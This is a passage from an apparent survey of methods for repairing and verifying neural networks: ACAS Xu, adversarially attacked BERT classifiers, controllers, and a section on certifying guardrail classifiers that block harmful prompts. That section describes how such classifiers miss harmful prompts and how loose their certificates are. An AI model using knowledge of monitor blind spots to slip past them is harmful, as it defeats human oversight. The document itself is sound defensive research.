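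The first experiment used SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, and 752 photographs of a kind that such networks often misclassify. For instance, SqueezeNet had labelled a fox squirrel a sea lion with 99% confidence. The second experiment used a small network that reads handwritten digits but fails when fog covers them. The specification was a set of lines, each running from a clear image to a foggy version of it, and the network had to read the digit correctly at every point on each line. With 100 lines, there were 16,024 key points.

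The third experiment repaired the ACAS Xu network that had violated property 8. The network's input has five dimensions, but finding all the linear pieces was practical only in one or two, so the researchers repaired it only on ten flat slices through the region. Because a linear program cannot express an either-or condition, they required the network to give, at each key point, whichever of the two permitted answers it already ranked higher, which is stricter than property 8.

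| Task | Method | Harm to other inputs | Transfer to unseen failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 752 photographs | Provable repair, best layer | 5.3 points of accuracy lost | Not measured |
| | Fine-tuning, two settings | 13.4 and 15.4 points lost | Not measured |
| Foggy digits, 100 lines | Provable repair, two layers | 2.4 and 5.9 points lost | 42.9 and 46.0 points gained |
| | Fine-tuning, two settings | 3.2 and 31.4 points lost | 60.0 and 37.7 points gained |
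| ACAS Xu, ten slices | Provable repair | 0 of 5,466 inputs spoiled | 5,176 of 5,466 fixed |
| | Fine-tuning | 650 of 5,466 inputs spoiled | 5,250 of 5,466 fixed |

Provable repair did less harm on the photographs, but the 5.3-point figure is for the layer that did best on the same images used to measure that harm. Repairing early layers did far more harm. Of the ten layers tried on all 752 photographs, seven could be repaired, two provably could not, and the attempt on one ran out of time.

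On the foggy digits, the better of the two fine-tuning settings transferred more than provable repair did, with similar harm. The worse setting lost 31.4 points, and a run with 50 lines ended close to random guessing. Fine-tuning can work very well, but developers have to find the right settings, and even then they have no guarantee for the inputs between their samples. Provable repair has no such settings, and its result on the 100 lines is guaranteed.

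On the ACAS Xu network, the repair took 21 seconds, whereas an earlier exact method had run for days and repaired only three points. Fine-tuning increased the number of errors on its own training points. The provable repair was clearly better here, but 290 of the 5,466 unseen failures remained. Each is a counterexample to property 8, so the repaired network still violates that property. The proof rules out failures only on ten flat slices, which have no volume in a five-dimensional region.

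### Regions with too many corners

Even a simple box has too many corners when it has many dimensions. A box around a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, a 237-digit number, not counting the pieces inside it. Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid using corners. Their failing cases are images that an attacker has altered slightly to change the label. For each one, they train a small extra network, called a patch, for a neighbourhood made up of the original image and all images in which no pixel differs from it by more than a set amount. When an input lies in that neighbourhood, the repaired system adds the patch's output to the original network's.

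Chi and colleagues train the patch using a verifier that calculates an upper bound on how much any wrong label's score could exceed the right label's, anywhere in the neighbourhood. Once training has pushed this bound below zero for every wrong label, no image in the neighbourhood can be misclassified. They report such proofs for all of their repair cases on several image datasets. For an input outside every neighbourhood, a heuristic picks which patches to apply, and the proofs do not cover the result.

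The neighbourhoods make sense for images because a tiny change to every pixel leaves the picture looking the same. Text has no equally natural measure of distance, because replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and rewording the whole sentence can leave its meaning unchanged.

### Repairing a text classifier

In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) repaired BERT and DistilBERT, two transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Both are encoders, which read a text and assign it a label. One task was to decide whether a film review is positive, and the other whether one sentence follows from another. The failing cases were between 47 and 108 texts that the model labelled wrongly after attack programs had altered them, for example with typing errors or synonyms.

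In a model with two labels, the final layer has only 1,536 weights, which leaves little room to satisfy many constraints at once. WARP therefore changes only the layer before it, which has 589,824 weights. For each text, it computes the gap, which is the score of the right label minus the highest score of any other label. The answer is correct when the gap is positive. WARP does not freeze the switches, so the gap is not exactly linear in the weights, and the method approximates it using the slope at the current weights. If aᵢ is that slope for text i and β is the list of weight changes, the gap grows by about aᵢ · β.

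Each round solves a quadratic program, which is like a linear program except that the cost contains squares:

minimise ‖β‖² + 50 (ξ₁ + ξ₂ + …), where every ξᵢ ≥ 0,

gapᵢ + aᵢ · β + ξᵢ ≥ 1 for every failing text i,

gapⱼ + aⱼ · β ≥ 0.3 for every text j whose label must stay the same.

The first constraint requires a correct answer with some margin, but ξᵢ lets a failing text fall short in one round, with a penalty. The second protects 800 ordinary reviews or 200 ordinary sentence pairs and allows no shortfall. The tiny network needed this kind of constraint at x = 1. The program recalculates the slopes after each round and stops when every failing text has an actual gap of at least 1, which took four to six rounds.

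The guarantee for the failing texts therefore comes from checking them directly. A classifier of this kind gives the same answer every time, so one run on a listed text proves how it labels that text. The preservation constraints hold only to within the approximation's error. On the film reviews, 2 of 800 protected texts ended up below the required margin with DistilBERT and 14 of 800 with BERT, but the models still labelled all of them correctly.

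Hsu and colleagues compared WARP with fine-tuning the whole model and with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on. They attached the add-on to the same layer that WARP repairs. WARP and full fine-tuning corrected every failing text, while LoRA corrected between 45.5% and 91.9%. The table gives accuracy on texts that none of the methods had used.

| Task and model | Ordinary texts: WARP | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Attacked texts: WARP | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
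|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, DistilBERT | 91.4% | 93.6% | 97.5% | 69.0% | 50.2% | 56.7% |
| Reviews, BERT | 92.7% | 93.8% | 98.0% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| Sentence pairs, DistilBERT | 83.8% | 80.8% | 97.0% | 44.1% | 36.3% | 32.3% |
| Sentence pairs, BERT | 86.2% | 87.4% | 99.0% | 47.9% | 40.1% | 40.6% |

WARP did best on unseen attacks in all four cases, although on the sentence pairs it still got fewer than half right, which is worse than random guessing. It also considerably reduced accuracy on ordinary texts. Hsu and colleagues had chosen texts that the model labelled correctly just before the repair, so an accuracy of 91.4% means that the repair made the model mislabel 8.6% of them. On the sentence pairs, the figure was about 14% to 16%. These errors occurred even though WARP protected a few hundred other texts.

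When no texts were protected, the repaired DistilBERT labelled only 0.8% of ordinary reviews correctly, but 79.5% of the unseen attacked ones. Since there are only two labels, the model had reversed almost all its answers on ordinary reviews. Reversal would also explain its success on attacked reviews, because it had been right on about 21% of them before the repair and would be right on the other 79% after switching every label. Like the guard that denies every refund, this repair fixed the failing cases but made the system useless for ordinary ones. With 2,400 protected reviews, accuracy rose to 95.8% on ordinary reviews and fell to 64.3% on attacked ones.

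### How far the certified radius reaches

WARP also gives each repaired text a certified radius, a distance within which the label cannot change. The calculation needs a number L, which limits how much the scores can move when the input to the repaired layer moves by one unit. Hsu and colleagues get L by multiplying the largest factors by which the repaired layer and the final layer can stretch a vector. The radius is then

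ε = gap / (2L).

The distance is between vectors of 768 numbers, the form in which a text reaches the repaired layer. It does not measure how much the wording changes, so a single typing error might move the vector further than a complete paraphrase. The proof does not cover the layers before the repaired one, which turn words into the vector. The only way to find the vector for a rewording is to run the model on it, which already reveals the label.

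In practice, the attacked texts were far outside the certified radius. For DistilBERT, Hsu and colleagues measured the distance from each of the 1,207 unseen attacked reviews to the nearest repaired text. Only five were within 20 times the certified radius, and the median distance was about 37 times the radius. For BERT, whose radii were roughly a tenth as large, every attacked text was at least 90 times the radius away. WARP's improvement on unseen attacks is therefore an experimental result that the certificate does not explain or guarantee.

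The researchers also moved the vectors in random directions until the label changed. The median distance was 25 times the certified radius for DistilBERT and 250 to 400 times for BERT. They conclude that the models are much more robust than the certificate guarantees. This is weak evidence for DistilBERT, because in 768 dimensions nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the most damaging one. Even if L were exact, a random search would find its first change at more than ten times the certified radius.

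Both models are classifiers, not agents, so none of these results covers a series of actions in which each affects the next. Hsu and colleagues suggest adapting the method to models that generate text, but note that the gap might need a new definition.

### Certifying guardrail classifiers

Some classifiers do protect language model agents. A guardrail classifier scores how harmful a prompt or reply is, so that the surrounding system can block it. It is a neural network, unlike the guard in the refund example, which follows an explicit rule. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that such classifiers catch a whole region of harmful prompts. They trained three, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on toxic language.

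They too defined the region in terms of vectors. They ran 10,000 harmful prompts through each classifier, recorded the vector that reaches its last layer, and drew a box around the resulting points. The last layer multiplies each coordinate xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds a constant b and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A higher sum always gives a higher score, so the lowest score in the box is at a single corner. If coordinate i ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ, the sum there is

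Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

If the score at that corner is above the blocking threshold, the classifier flags every vector in the box. This check takes one short calculation, even for a model with eight billion weights, because it leaves out everything before the last layer.

No box passed, whether the researchers drew one large box or several smaller ones around clusters of prompts. A failed box does not by itself reveal a dangerous prompt, because the worst corner may be a vector that no text produces, and a vector cannot be turned back into text. But some of the harmful prompts used to draw the boxes had scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. A single box that contains those prompts is bound to fail, and an ordinary test on the same prompts would have revealed the same misses. Even if the single box for the Llama classifier had passed, the guarantee would have covered only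 23% of the harmful prompts that the researchers had held back.

For a less strict guarantee, Kezins and colleagues fitted bell-shaped distributions to the harmful vectors and calculated what share of the fitted distribution scores above the threshold. The table compares that share with how many of 100 harmful test prompts each classifier flagged at the same threshold.

| Classifier | Harmful test prompts flagged | Certified share of the fitted distribution |
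|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% |
| BERT | 86% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 80% |

The certified share is not a reliable estimate of how many harmful prompts a classifier will catch. The classifier that missed the most test prompts has the highest certified share, above that of the classifier that missed none. The calculation is exact for the fitted distribution, but real prompts may not follow that distribution. For Llama, 10,000 prompts were too few to estimate how the coordinates vary together, so the researchers fitted a simpler distribution that leaves this out.

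Without repairing the classifiers, Kezins and colleagues lowered the threshold so that each one flagged all 100 harmful test prompts, then repeated the calculation. BERT's certified share rose from 55% to 100%, but BERT also flagged 59 of 100 harmless prompts at that threshold.

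## 2021 to 2024: repeated repair, and whether it ends

Sotoudeh and Thakur could calculate a repair of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network only on flat slices of its input space. Repeated training can cover regions with volume. A program searches for an input on which the network violates the required property, trains the network further with that input included, and repeats this until a verifier proves that no violations remain. This is the CEGIS loop, with a neural network in place of the program being synthesized and training in place of the synthesizer. Because the network's inputs are real numbers, the loop may keep finding new counterexamples and never end.

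### Training against violations

The tool that Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, describe begins by turning the property into a number that is negative exactly when the network violates it. An example is property 2 of ACAS Xu, the rule that "clear of conflict" must never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The networks advise whatever has the lowest score, so the worst score is the highest one, and the number is

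f = (highest of the other four scores) − (score of "clear of conflict").

If "clear of conflict" scores 12 and the highest of the others is 10, f is −2 and the input is a counterexample. A general-purpose optimisation program searches the region for the input with the lowest f. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues found that more repairs succeeded when they used the worst violation the search could find than when they stopped at the first negative value.

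The next step is retraining. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures the network's errors on its training data. SpecRepair adds a penalty for each counterexample:

loss + μ₁ max(0, −f₁) + μ₂ max(0, −f₂) + …

Here f₁ is the value of f at the first counterexample, and μ₁ is a penalty weight that starts at 1. In the example the penalty is 2, and it falls to zero once the network satisfies the property at that input. If the counterexample remains after a round of training, SpecRepair doubles its penalty weight and trains again. The original loss stays in the sum throughout, which discourages repairs that fix the counterexamples but make the network wrong on other inputs.

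When the search finds no more violations, SpecRepair runs a verifier called ERAN. The search is fast but can miss violations, so only ERAN can prove that none remain. If ERAN finds a violation, the tool returns to retraining. ERAN can also stop without an answer. Usually ERAN has to run only once.

The researchers compared SpecRepair with two other tools that produced some repairs, and checked every result with ERAN. nRepair sends violating inputs to a modified copy of the network, and DL2 builds the property into training but does not verify the outcome. For the images, each repair had to hold for one picture and every version of it with slightly changed pixels.

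| Task | Tool | Repairs proved | Median accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 36 cases | SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% |
| | nRepair | 29 | 87.6% |
| | DL2 | 3 | 93.4% |
| Handwritten digits, 100 cases | SpecRepair | 100 | 96.0% |
| | nRepair | 84 | 97.3% |
| | DL2 | 10 | 91.9% |
| Small colour photographs, 100 cases | SpecRepair | 88 | 69.6% |
| | DL2 | 100 | 61.8% |

SpecRepair combined proofs with good accuracy more consistently than the others, but all 28 of its successes on ACAS Xu concerned property 2, which Katz and colleagues had decided was the wrong requirement. It reached its three-hour limit on property 8, the one that needed a real repair, and also timed out on a combination of five properties. On the digits, it protected ten pictures at once in all ten attempts and 25 at once in three of four, with accuracy falling to about 93%.

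The training data for ACAS Xu were not public, so accuracy was measured as agreement with the original network on random inputs. One repaired network is listed at only 14.5% agreement, although its scores had changed by just 0.15 on average. Its proof is still valid because property 2 restricts only when "clear of conflict" may be ranked last, so the rest of the advice can change. A later repair of the same network used a different search for counterexamples and kept 99.5% agreement.

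### When the loop has to end

SpecRepair stops when it runs out of time, so its timeouts do not reveal whether a longer run would have succeeded. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, asked whether the loop is certain to finish if it has unlimited time. They wrote repair as a single problem:

minimise J(θ) subject to f(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every input x in the region,

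where θ stands for the weights and J for the cost of changing them, such as lost accuracy. A region of real numbers contains infinitely many inputs, so the problem has infinitely many constraints. Problems of this form belong to robust optimisation, a field that looks for decisions that hold up under every case in a given set. The repair loop replaces the infinite list with a finite one, finds the cheapest weights for that list, and asks the verifier for an input at which those weights fail.

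If the loop ends, the final weights are optimal. They have the lowest objective value of any weights that satisfy the finite list of constraints, and they also satisfy every other constraint, so no weights that satisfy them all can have a lower value. This assumes that each round finds the weights with the lowest value, which ordinary training only approximates.

Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop ends for linear regression models, linear classifiers and single ReLU neurons when the property is linear and the region is a box. Like the interval repair of the tiny network, the proof relies on corners. For these models, the worst violation in a box can always be found at a corner, and a box has finitely many corners, so the verifier must eventually return a corner that is already on the list. The current weights satisfy the property at every input on the list, including this corner.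 Since this corner is the worst input in the box, every other input also satisfies the property, and the loop ends.

In a network with several layers, the worst violation can be anywhere inside the box and can move whenever the weights change, so the corner argument fails. For one small network, the loop provably never ends. This network has a single weight θ and two outputs, relu(−θ) and relu(θ − x). The property requires the outputs to add up to at least 1 for every real number x. The repair minimizes relu(−θ), which is 0 for any θ of 0 or more.

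The loop starts with θ = 0. At x = 0 both outputs are 0, which violates the property. Raising θ to 1 fixes that input and keeps the repair objective at its minimum of 0. Now x = 1 gives two zeros, so θ rises to 2, and then x = 2 fails. Each repair removes the latest counterexample and creates another at a larger x. Setting θ = −1 at the start would have solved the problem, because the first output is then 1 for every x. That solution has an objective of 1, and the loop never selects it because a repair with an objective of 0 can always fix the finite list of counterexamples, even though each such repair moves θ further from −1.

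The example depends on x having no upper limit. If x could not exceed 10, the same loop would stop at θ = 11. Pixel values and aircraft sensor readings do have limits, and Boetius and colleagues could not prove whether the loop always ends for networks with bounded inputs. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) later proved that a different procedure always ends for controllers that divide their inputs into finitely many cells.

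An endless loop wastes time but never produces a false proof, since a network counts as proved only once it passes the verifier. A developer who stops the loop early has a network that handles every counterexample found so far and may fail on others.

### The worst violation or any violation

All the termination proofs assume that the verifier returns the worst violation. Most verifiers stop at the first violation they find, which is enough to show that a network is unsafe. Boetius and colleagues showed that with such a verifier the repair loop can run forever, even on a model with one weight and a bounded input.

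The model computes θ − x, and the property requires the result to be at least 0 for every x from 0 to 1. The smallest θ that satisfies the property is 1. Each repair minimizes the size of θ, so it raises θ only to the largest counterexample found so far.

| Round | Worst violation | θ after repair | An arbitrary violation | θ after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 1 | 1, finished | x = 1/6 | 1/6 |
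| 2 | | | x = 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | | | x = 3/10 | 3/10 |
| 4 | | | x = 1/3 | 1/3 |

The arbitrary violations follow the formula 1/2 − 1/(N + 2), where N is the round number. Each is a genuine counterexample when the verifier returns it, but they approach 1/2 without passing it. The weight therefore never exceeds 1/2, and every x between 1/2 and 1 continues to fail.

To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers modified ERAN so that it could either stop at the first violation or continue to the worst. They repaired four kinds of network both ways, using SpecRepair's penalised training. Searching for the worst violation often saved rounds on the larger networks, but each search took longer, and stopping early usually took less time overall. With a three-hour limit per repair, repairs using the early-stopping verifier succeeded on every ACAS Xu network that violated property 2, compared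 with 82.5% using the worst-violation verifier. For the handwritten-digit networks, the success rates were 100% and 96%, and for the two smaller kinds of network they were equal.

The failed repairs either ran out of time or stopped because training could not remove a counterexample it had been given, and none had an unusually high number of rounds. The endless sequence in the table requires a verifier that keeps returning exactly the inputs that prolong it, which an ordinary search has no particular tendency to do. But the experiments cannot rule out such a sequence, and Boetius and colleagues leave open why the loop ends so reliably in practice.

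The theory did improve one kind of repair. Some databases use small linear models to predict where a record is stored, and each prediction has to stay within a fixed error. The worst error for each requirement is at one of the two ends of an interval, so two constraints per requirement can replace the infinite list, and the whole problem can be solved at once, without a loop. Under the stricter error limit, this method gave 72% of the models a valid repair or confirmed that they needed none. SpecRepair reached 58%, and an earlier tool, Ouroboros, reached 30%. Apart from small numerical tolerances, the remaining 28% have no valid repair.

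### Protecting what already works

The violations discussed so far are single wrong answers. An agent that steers a vehicle gives a series of answers, and each one changes the situation for the next. The property then applies to a whole run, and a counterexample is a starting state from which the run violates it. The verifier therefore needs a model of the agent's surroundings in addition to the network.

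Changing the weights to fix runs from one starting state can easily make runs from another fail. *Safe-by-Repair* (Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2022) repaired one known failing state while keeping a separate set of states safe, for controllers with a special structure called a two-level lattice. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) posed the problem for neural network controllers more generally. Repairing every starting state may be impossible, so its method, ISAR, tries to repair as many as it can without losing any that a verifier has already proved safe.

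One of their test cases is an underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. The researchers divided its starting positions and headings into 2,000 small regions and ran a verifier, Verisig, on each. Verisig over-approximates the vehicle's movements, so a region that fails verification may still be safe. The researchers also simulated 100 starts from each region. The regions fall into three groups: those proved safe, those with at least one failed simulation, and those with neither result.

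Each simulated run gets a score, which for the vehicle is its smallest distance from either limit, and is negative if it crosses one. ISAR takes the failing region with the best average score, since that is probably the easiest to repair, and makes small random changes to the weights. It keeps a change that improves a combined total:

average score of the failing runs + average logarithm of the protected runs' scores.

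The logarithm drops steeply as a score approaches zero, so any change that brings a protected run close to failure sharply lowers the total. Early on, ISAR also accepts some changes that lower the total, a technique called simulated annealing that helps keep the search from getting stuck. A separate check then rejects any change that makes a protected run fail. Once all 100 runs from a region succeed, ISAR adds that region to the protected group and moves on to the next.

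Verisig runs only before and after the repair, because it took about four minutes per region for the vehicle and over half an hour for the second test case. During the repair, the protection covers only the sampled runs. A protected region could fail the final check, but none did.

### Why the repair rates differ

The second test case was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car has to climb out of a valley to a point near the top of a hill within 110 seconds. ISAR did much worse there.

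| | Underwater vehicle | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
| Regions in total | 2,000 | 900 |
| With a proof, before and after | 141 → 173 | 366 → 469 |
| With a failed run, before and after | 896 → 166 | 523 → 410 |
| With neither, before and after | 963 → 1,661 | 11 → 21 |
| Failing regions repaired by ISAR | 730 (81.4%) | 123 (23.5%) |
| Repaired without protection | 730 (81.4%) | 189 (36.1%) |
| Proved regions lost without protection | 9 | 29 |

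In the lower half of the table, annealing repaired the same number of the vehicle's regions with and without protection. On Mountain Car, protection reduced the number from 189 to 123, so some repairs there apparently could not be made without breaking starts that already worked. But even without protection, annealing repaired little more than a third of Mountain Car's failing regions, so most of the gap between the vehicle and Mountain Car has another cause, which Lu and colleagues do not identify. The size of the failures is a plausible explanation. In the vehicle's failing regions, the worst run crossed a limit by an average of 0.24 metres, in a corridor 40 metres wide. In Mountain Car's, the worst run stopped an average of 0.37 units short of the goal, and the best possible run goes only 0.15 units past it.

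The researchers also tried following the slope of the total instead of making random changes. This repaired nothing in either case, because every step they tried made at least one protected run fail.

These figures count a region as repaired if 100 simulated runs from it succeeded. By the formula for clean reruns, up to about 3% of the starts in such a region could still fail. Mountain Car had fewer repaired regions than the vehicle but gained more proved ones. The vehicle gained only 32 proved regions, so at least 698 of its 730 repaired regions have no proof. Mountain Car gained 103, nearly all of them from its 123 repaired regions.

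Repair in Mountain Car also caused new failures. It fixed 123 of 523 failing regions, which should have left 400, but 410 were failing afterwards. No proved region had failed, so the ten new failures must have come from the 11 regions that had neither a proof nor a failed run. ISAR does not protect such regions. If a controller works from a starting state that the verifier cannot handle, a repair can break it there without violating any guarantee.

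Later work does the proof before the update. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a range of weights within which a model provably keeps meeting its specification, then move every update back into that range. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) apply this to agents. They give each weight an interval, prove that every network within these intervals chooses a safe action wherever an unsafe one exists, and clip each weight to its interval after every training step, so no verifier has to run afterwards. The method needs an agent that is already safe on the old task and a list of which actions are unsafe in which states. The researchers have shown it only on small grid worlds.

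### Repairing a safety critic alongside the agent

ISAR must simulate complete runs to evaluate each change of weights. Training like SpecRepair's would be more efficient, but it requires gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight affects f. For an agent, that effect passes through the network again at every step, and over a long run the gradients can become too large to use.

Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, propose learning f instead. A safety critic is a second model that predicts the lowest safety score the agent will reach from a given state. A negative prediction means the agent is heading for an unsafe state. Developers can train the critic on recorded runs, which already include some unsafe ones if the agent needs repair.

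The critic can be wrong. If it rates a failing start as safe, training has nothing to correct. Boetius and Leue therefore repair both models in turn:

1. Retrain the critic until it gives a negative score to every known start from which the agent still fails.
2. Retrain the agent until the critic gives none of the known starts a negative score.
3. Run the agent from those starts, and repeat the first two steps if any run still fails.

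The third step uses real or simulated runs, so the method does not rely on the critic's estimate of whether a failure has been fixed. Once the agent succeeds from all the known starts, a verifier can search for new ones from which it fails.

Developers without a verifier can still use the method when they detect unsafe behaviour, starting from the recorded failure. The repaired agent no longer fails from the starting states they know about. Proving that it is safe from every starting state requires a verifier, and the loop of verification and repair must end. Even then, the proof covers only a limited number of steps in a deterministic model of the environment.

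The critic adds a new way for the loop to run forever. After the first repair, the agent no longer fails in the old way, so the next round of critic training leaves out the old failures, and the critic may stop rating them as unsafe. Repair against the new critic can then return the agent to its original weights, restarting the cycle. Boetius and Leue suggest keeping the old unsafe runs in the critic's training data, much as the outer loop keeps its old counterexamples. They have not tested the method experimentally.

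## 2026: repairing controllers from failed safety proofs

ISAR repairs controllers using simulated runs. Two methods from November 2026, VESPA and ReachECO, use information from failed safety proofs. When a proof fails, the verifier has already calculated which states the controller can reach, when a violation may first occur and which actions lead to it.

### A car that is already too fast

A violation may become visible long after the action that caused it. Kresse and colleagues give the example of a car that is going too fast to stop before an obstacle. The same problem arises in one of their benchmarks, where a car approaches a lead vehicle that moves at constant speed. A controller chooses the car's acceleration ten times a second, and full braking cuts the closing speed by 10 metres per second at each step. Reducing a closing speed of v to zero therefore uses up v²/200 metres of the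 gap.

Suppose the gap is 20 metres and the closing speed is 60 metres per second. The car needs 18 metres to stop, so it can still avoid a collision if it brakes at once. Instead, the controller coasts for one step and then brakes as hard as it can.

| Time | Gap | Closing speed | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m | 60 m/s | 18 m |
| 0.1 s | 14 m | 60 m/s | 18 m |
| 0.2 s | 8.5 m | 50 m/s | 12.5 m |
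| 0.3 s | 4 m | 40 m/s | 8 m |
| 0.4 s | 0.5 m | 30 m/s | 4.5 m |

The car hits the lead vehicle just after 0.4 seconds, but only the decision at time 0 was wrong. From 0.1 seconds onwards the controller does the best it can, so changing its later actions would not help. The last four states in the table belong to the losing set, which contains every state from which a violation is unavoidable. One formula gives this car's losing set. For many other systems, calculating the set takes too much computation, and for sufficiently general ones, no algorithm can always determine it.

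Checking one decision at a time, as was done with the ACAS Xu networks, would miss the mistake, because coasting at 20 metres looks harmless over only the next tenth of a second. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls such checks step-wise and distinguishes them from multi-step verification, which covers whole runs. Step-wise tools are more mature than multi-step ones.

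### Reachable sets and fixed points

A multi-step verifier usually calculates the reachable set, which contains all the states the system can get into from given starting states. It begins with the whole set of starting states, S₀. If π is the controller and f gives the next state after an action, each further set has to satisfy

Sₖ₊₁ ⊇ { f(s, π(s)) : s in Sₖ }.

If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, no run from any start is in an unsafe state at any of the steps. For a real vehicle, the verifier also has to cover the time between decisions, which is when the collision in the example happens.

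The formula uses "contains" rather than "equals" because an exact calculation is possible only in rare special cases, as *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) notes. Verifiers therefore calculate an over-approximation. Most calculate each set from the one before, as *POLAR-Express* (2023) describes, so an early error is carried into every later set and can grow.

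A calculation that stops after 200 steps proves safety only for those 200 steps, its finite horizon. The proof extends to all time if the verifier reaches an inductive fixed point, a step at which

Sₖ₊₁ ⊆ Sₖ.

Every state in Sₖ then leads only to states in Sₖ, so no run that enters Sₖ can leave it. The set is an invariant, like the limits on the refund guard's books, but here the verifier calculates it.

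*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four current tools performed on 12 benchmarks with neural network controllers. The networks were small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, but some benchmarks were still too hard. No tool could prove that a spacecraft would approach another one slowly enough, or find a run in which it didn't. On CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole, one tool succeeded, but only after its developers shrank the range of starting states to 40% of its original size in every dimension.

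VESPA and ReachECO avoid part of this difficulty by using controllers that divide the state space into finitely many regions and take one fixed action in each. The verifier can split a set of states along the region borders, so each piece has a single known action and there is no need to approximate a neural network.

### Retraining from traced-back violations

*VESPA* (König, Marton et al., 2026) repairs decision trees. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of comparisons, such as whether the pole's angle exceeds a set value. Since each comparison uses only one coordinate, the states that lead to the same final branch form a box. At each step, the verifier splits the current boxes along the tree's borders, applies each piece's action and draws a new box around the result.

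Drawing these boxes can add states that never occur. Suppose position and velocity can each be anything from 0 to 1, and the next position is their sum. The possible states then form a slanted parallelogram with an area of 1. The smallest upright box around it has an area of 2, so half of the box contains states that never occur. VESPA can instead use zonotopes, symmetric shapes that can have slanted sides and represent the parallelogram exactly. But cutting a zonotope along the tree's upright borders usually leaves a shape that isn't a zonotope, so the verifier has to enlarge it. König and colleagues used boxes for CartPole, where the tree switches actions often. They used zonotopes for MountainCarContinuous, a version of Mountain Car, because position and velocity strongly affect each other there.

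When a box leaves the safe region, VESPA takes the part outside and applies the recorded actions in reverse. For CartPole, it goes back ten steps, to a region from which the controller may still be able to avoid the violation. For MountainCarContinuous, it goes back all 200 steps to the start, because a failure to reach the goal shows only at the end.

The tree then trains further by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. Half of the training runs begin in the traced-back regions, and the other half begin from normal starts so that the tree keeps its existing abilities. After 100,000 simulated steps, the verifier checks the new tree. On CartPole, the new tree replaces the old one if its proof covers at least as many steps. On MountainCarContinuous, it has to be proved safe from more starts than the old one. The loop ends with a full proof or after 11 rounds for CartPole and 5 for MountainCarContinuous.

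König and colleagues tested whether the counterexamples helped by running the same loop with normal starts only. This control still used the verifier to accept or reject each new tree. The CartPole property requires the pole to stay within 12 degrees of upright and the cart to stay on its track for 200 steps. On MountainCarContinuous, the car has to reach the goal within 200 steps.

| | VESPA | Control without counterexamples |
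|---|---|---|
| CartPole: mean verified safe steps before repair | 63.8 | 63.8 |
| After two rounds | at least 85.1 | at least 74.5 |
| After the last round | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Runs that exhausted the verifier's memory | 40 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
| Mean return (496 before repair) | 423 | 477 |
| MountainCarContinuous: runs with a full proof | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Mean rounds to a proof, where both succeeded | 2.2 | 2.7 |

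The counterexamples made the repair faster. On CartPole, the control needed ten rounds to get as far as VESPA did in two. But the control achieved about three quarters of VESPA's final gain, so much of the improvement came from further training and from keeping only trees that passed the verifier. The real difference could be larger, because VESPA reached the memory limit more often, and runs that reach it are credited only with the steps verified by then.

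No CartPole tree was proven safe for all 200 steps. The repairs also lowered the return, the total reward a controller collects in a run. König and colleagues think the return fell because the retraining runs end at step 200, while the return covers 500 steps.

For MountainCarContinuous, the researchers divided the starting region into 16,384 parts, and the average input tree had a proof for 55.7% of the region. Of the 60 runs, 53 succeeded, ending with a proof for every starting position the task allows. Related proofs had covered 15% to 30% of those positions. The return rose from 84 to 92. The 60 runs came from only six distinct controllers, so they are less varied than runs from 60 different controllers would be.

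### Why a high return proves little

The rewards in CartPole closely match the safety property because the controller earns one point for every step, up to 500, until the pole falls too far or the cart leaves the track. Return should therefore be as good a proxy for safety here as in any task.

König and colleagues took six controllers that averaged at least 490 points over 30 runs and tried to verify them for 200 steps. None passed, and for one the proof covered only 27 steps. For two, they also found actual runs that broke the rule before step 200. One of these two failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starts. An evaluation with 1,000 runs would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a start.

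These failures are hard to see in an average because a few bad runs barely lower it. Short proofs can miss them too. Earlier work had verified CartPole trees for ten steps, and all six controllers passed that test.

### How far to trust a counterexample

VESPA's verifier labels a controller "safe" or "unsafe". A "safe" label is backed by a proof, but an "unsafe" label means only that a calculated set left the safe region or did not fully reach the goal in time. The violation could be spurious, and retraining would then focus on a problem that does not exist.

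For MountainCarContinuous, König and colleagues simulated 1,024 runs from each of 2,737 parts of the starting region that lacked a proof. For 98.6% of these parts, at least one run missed the goal, so nearly all the counterexamples corresponded to real failures.

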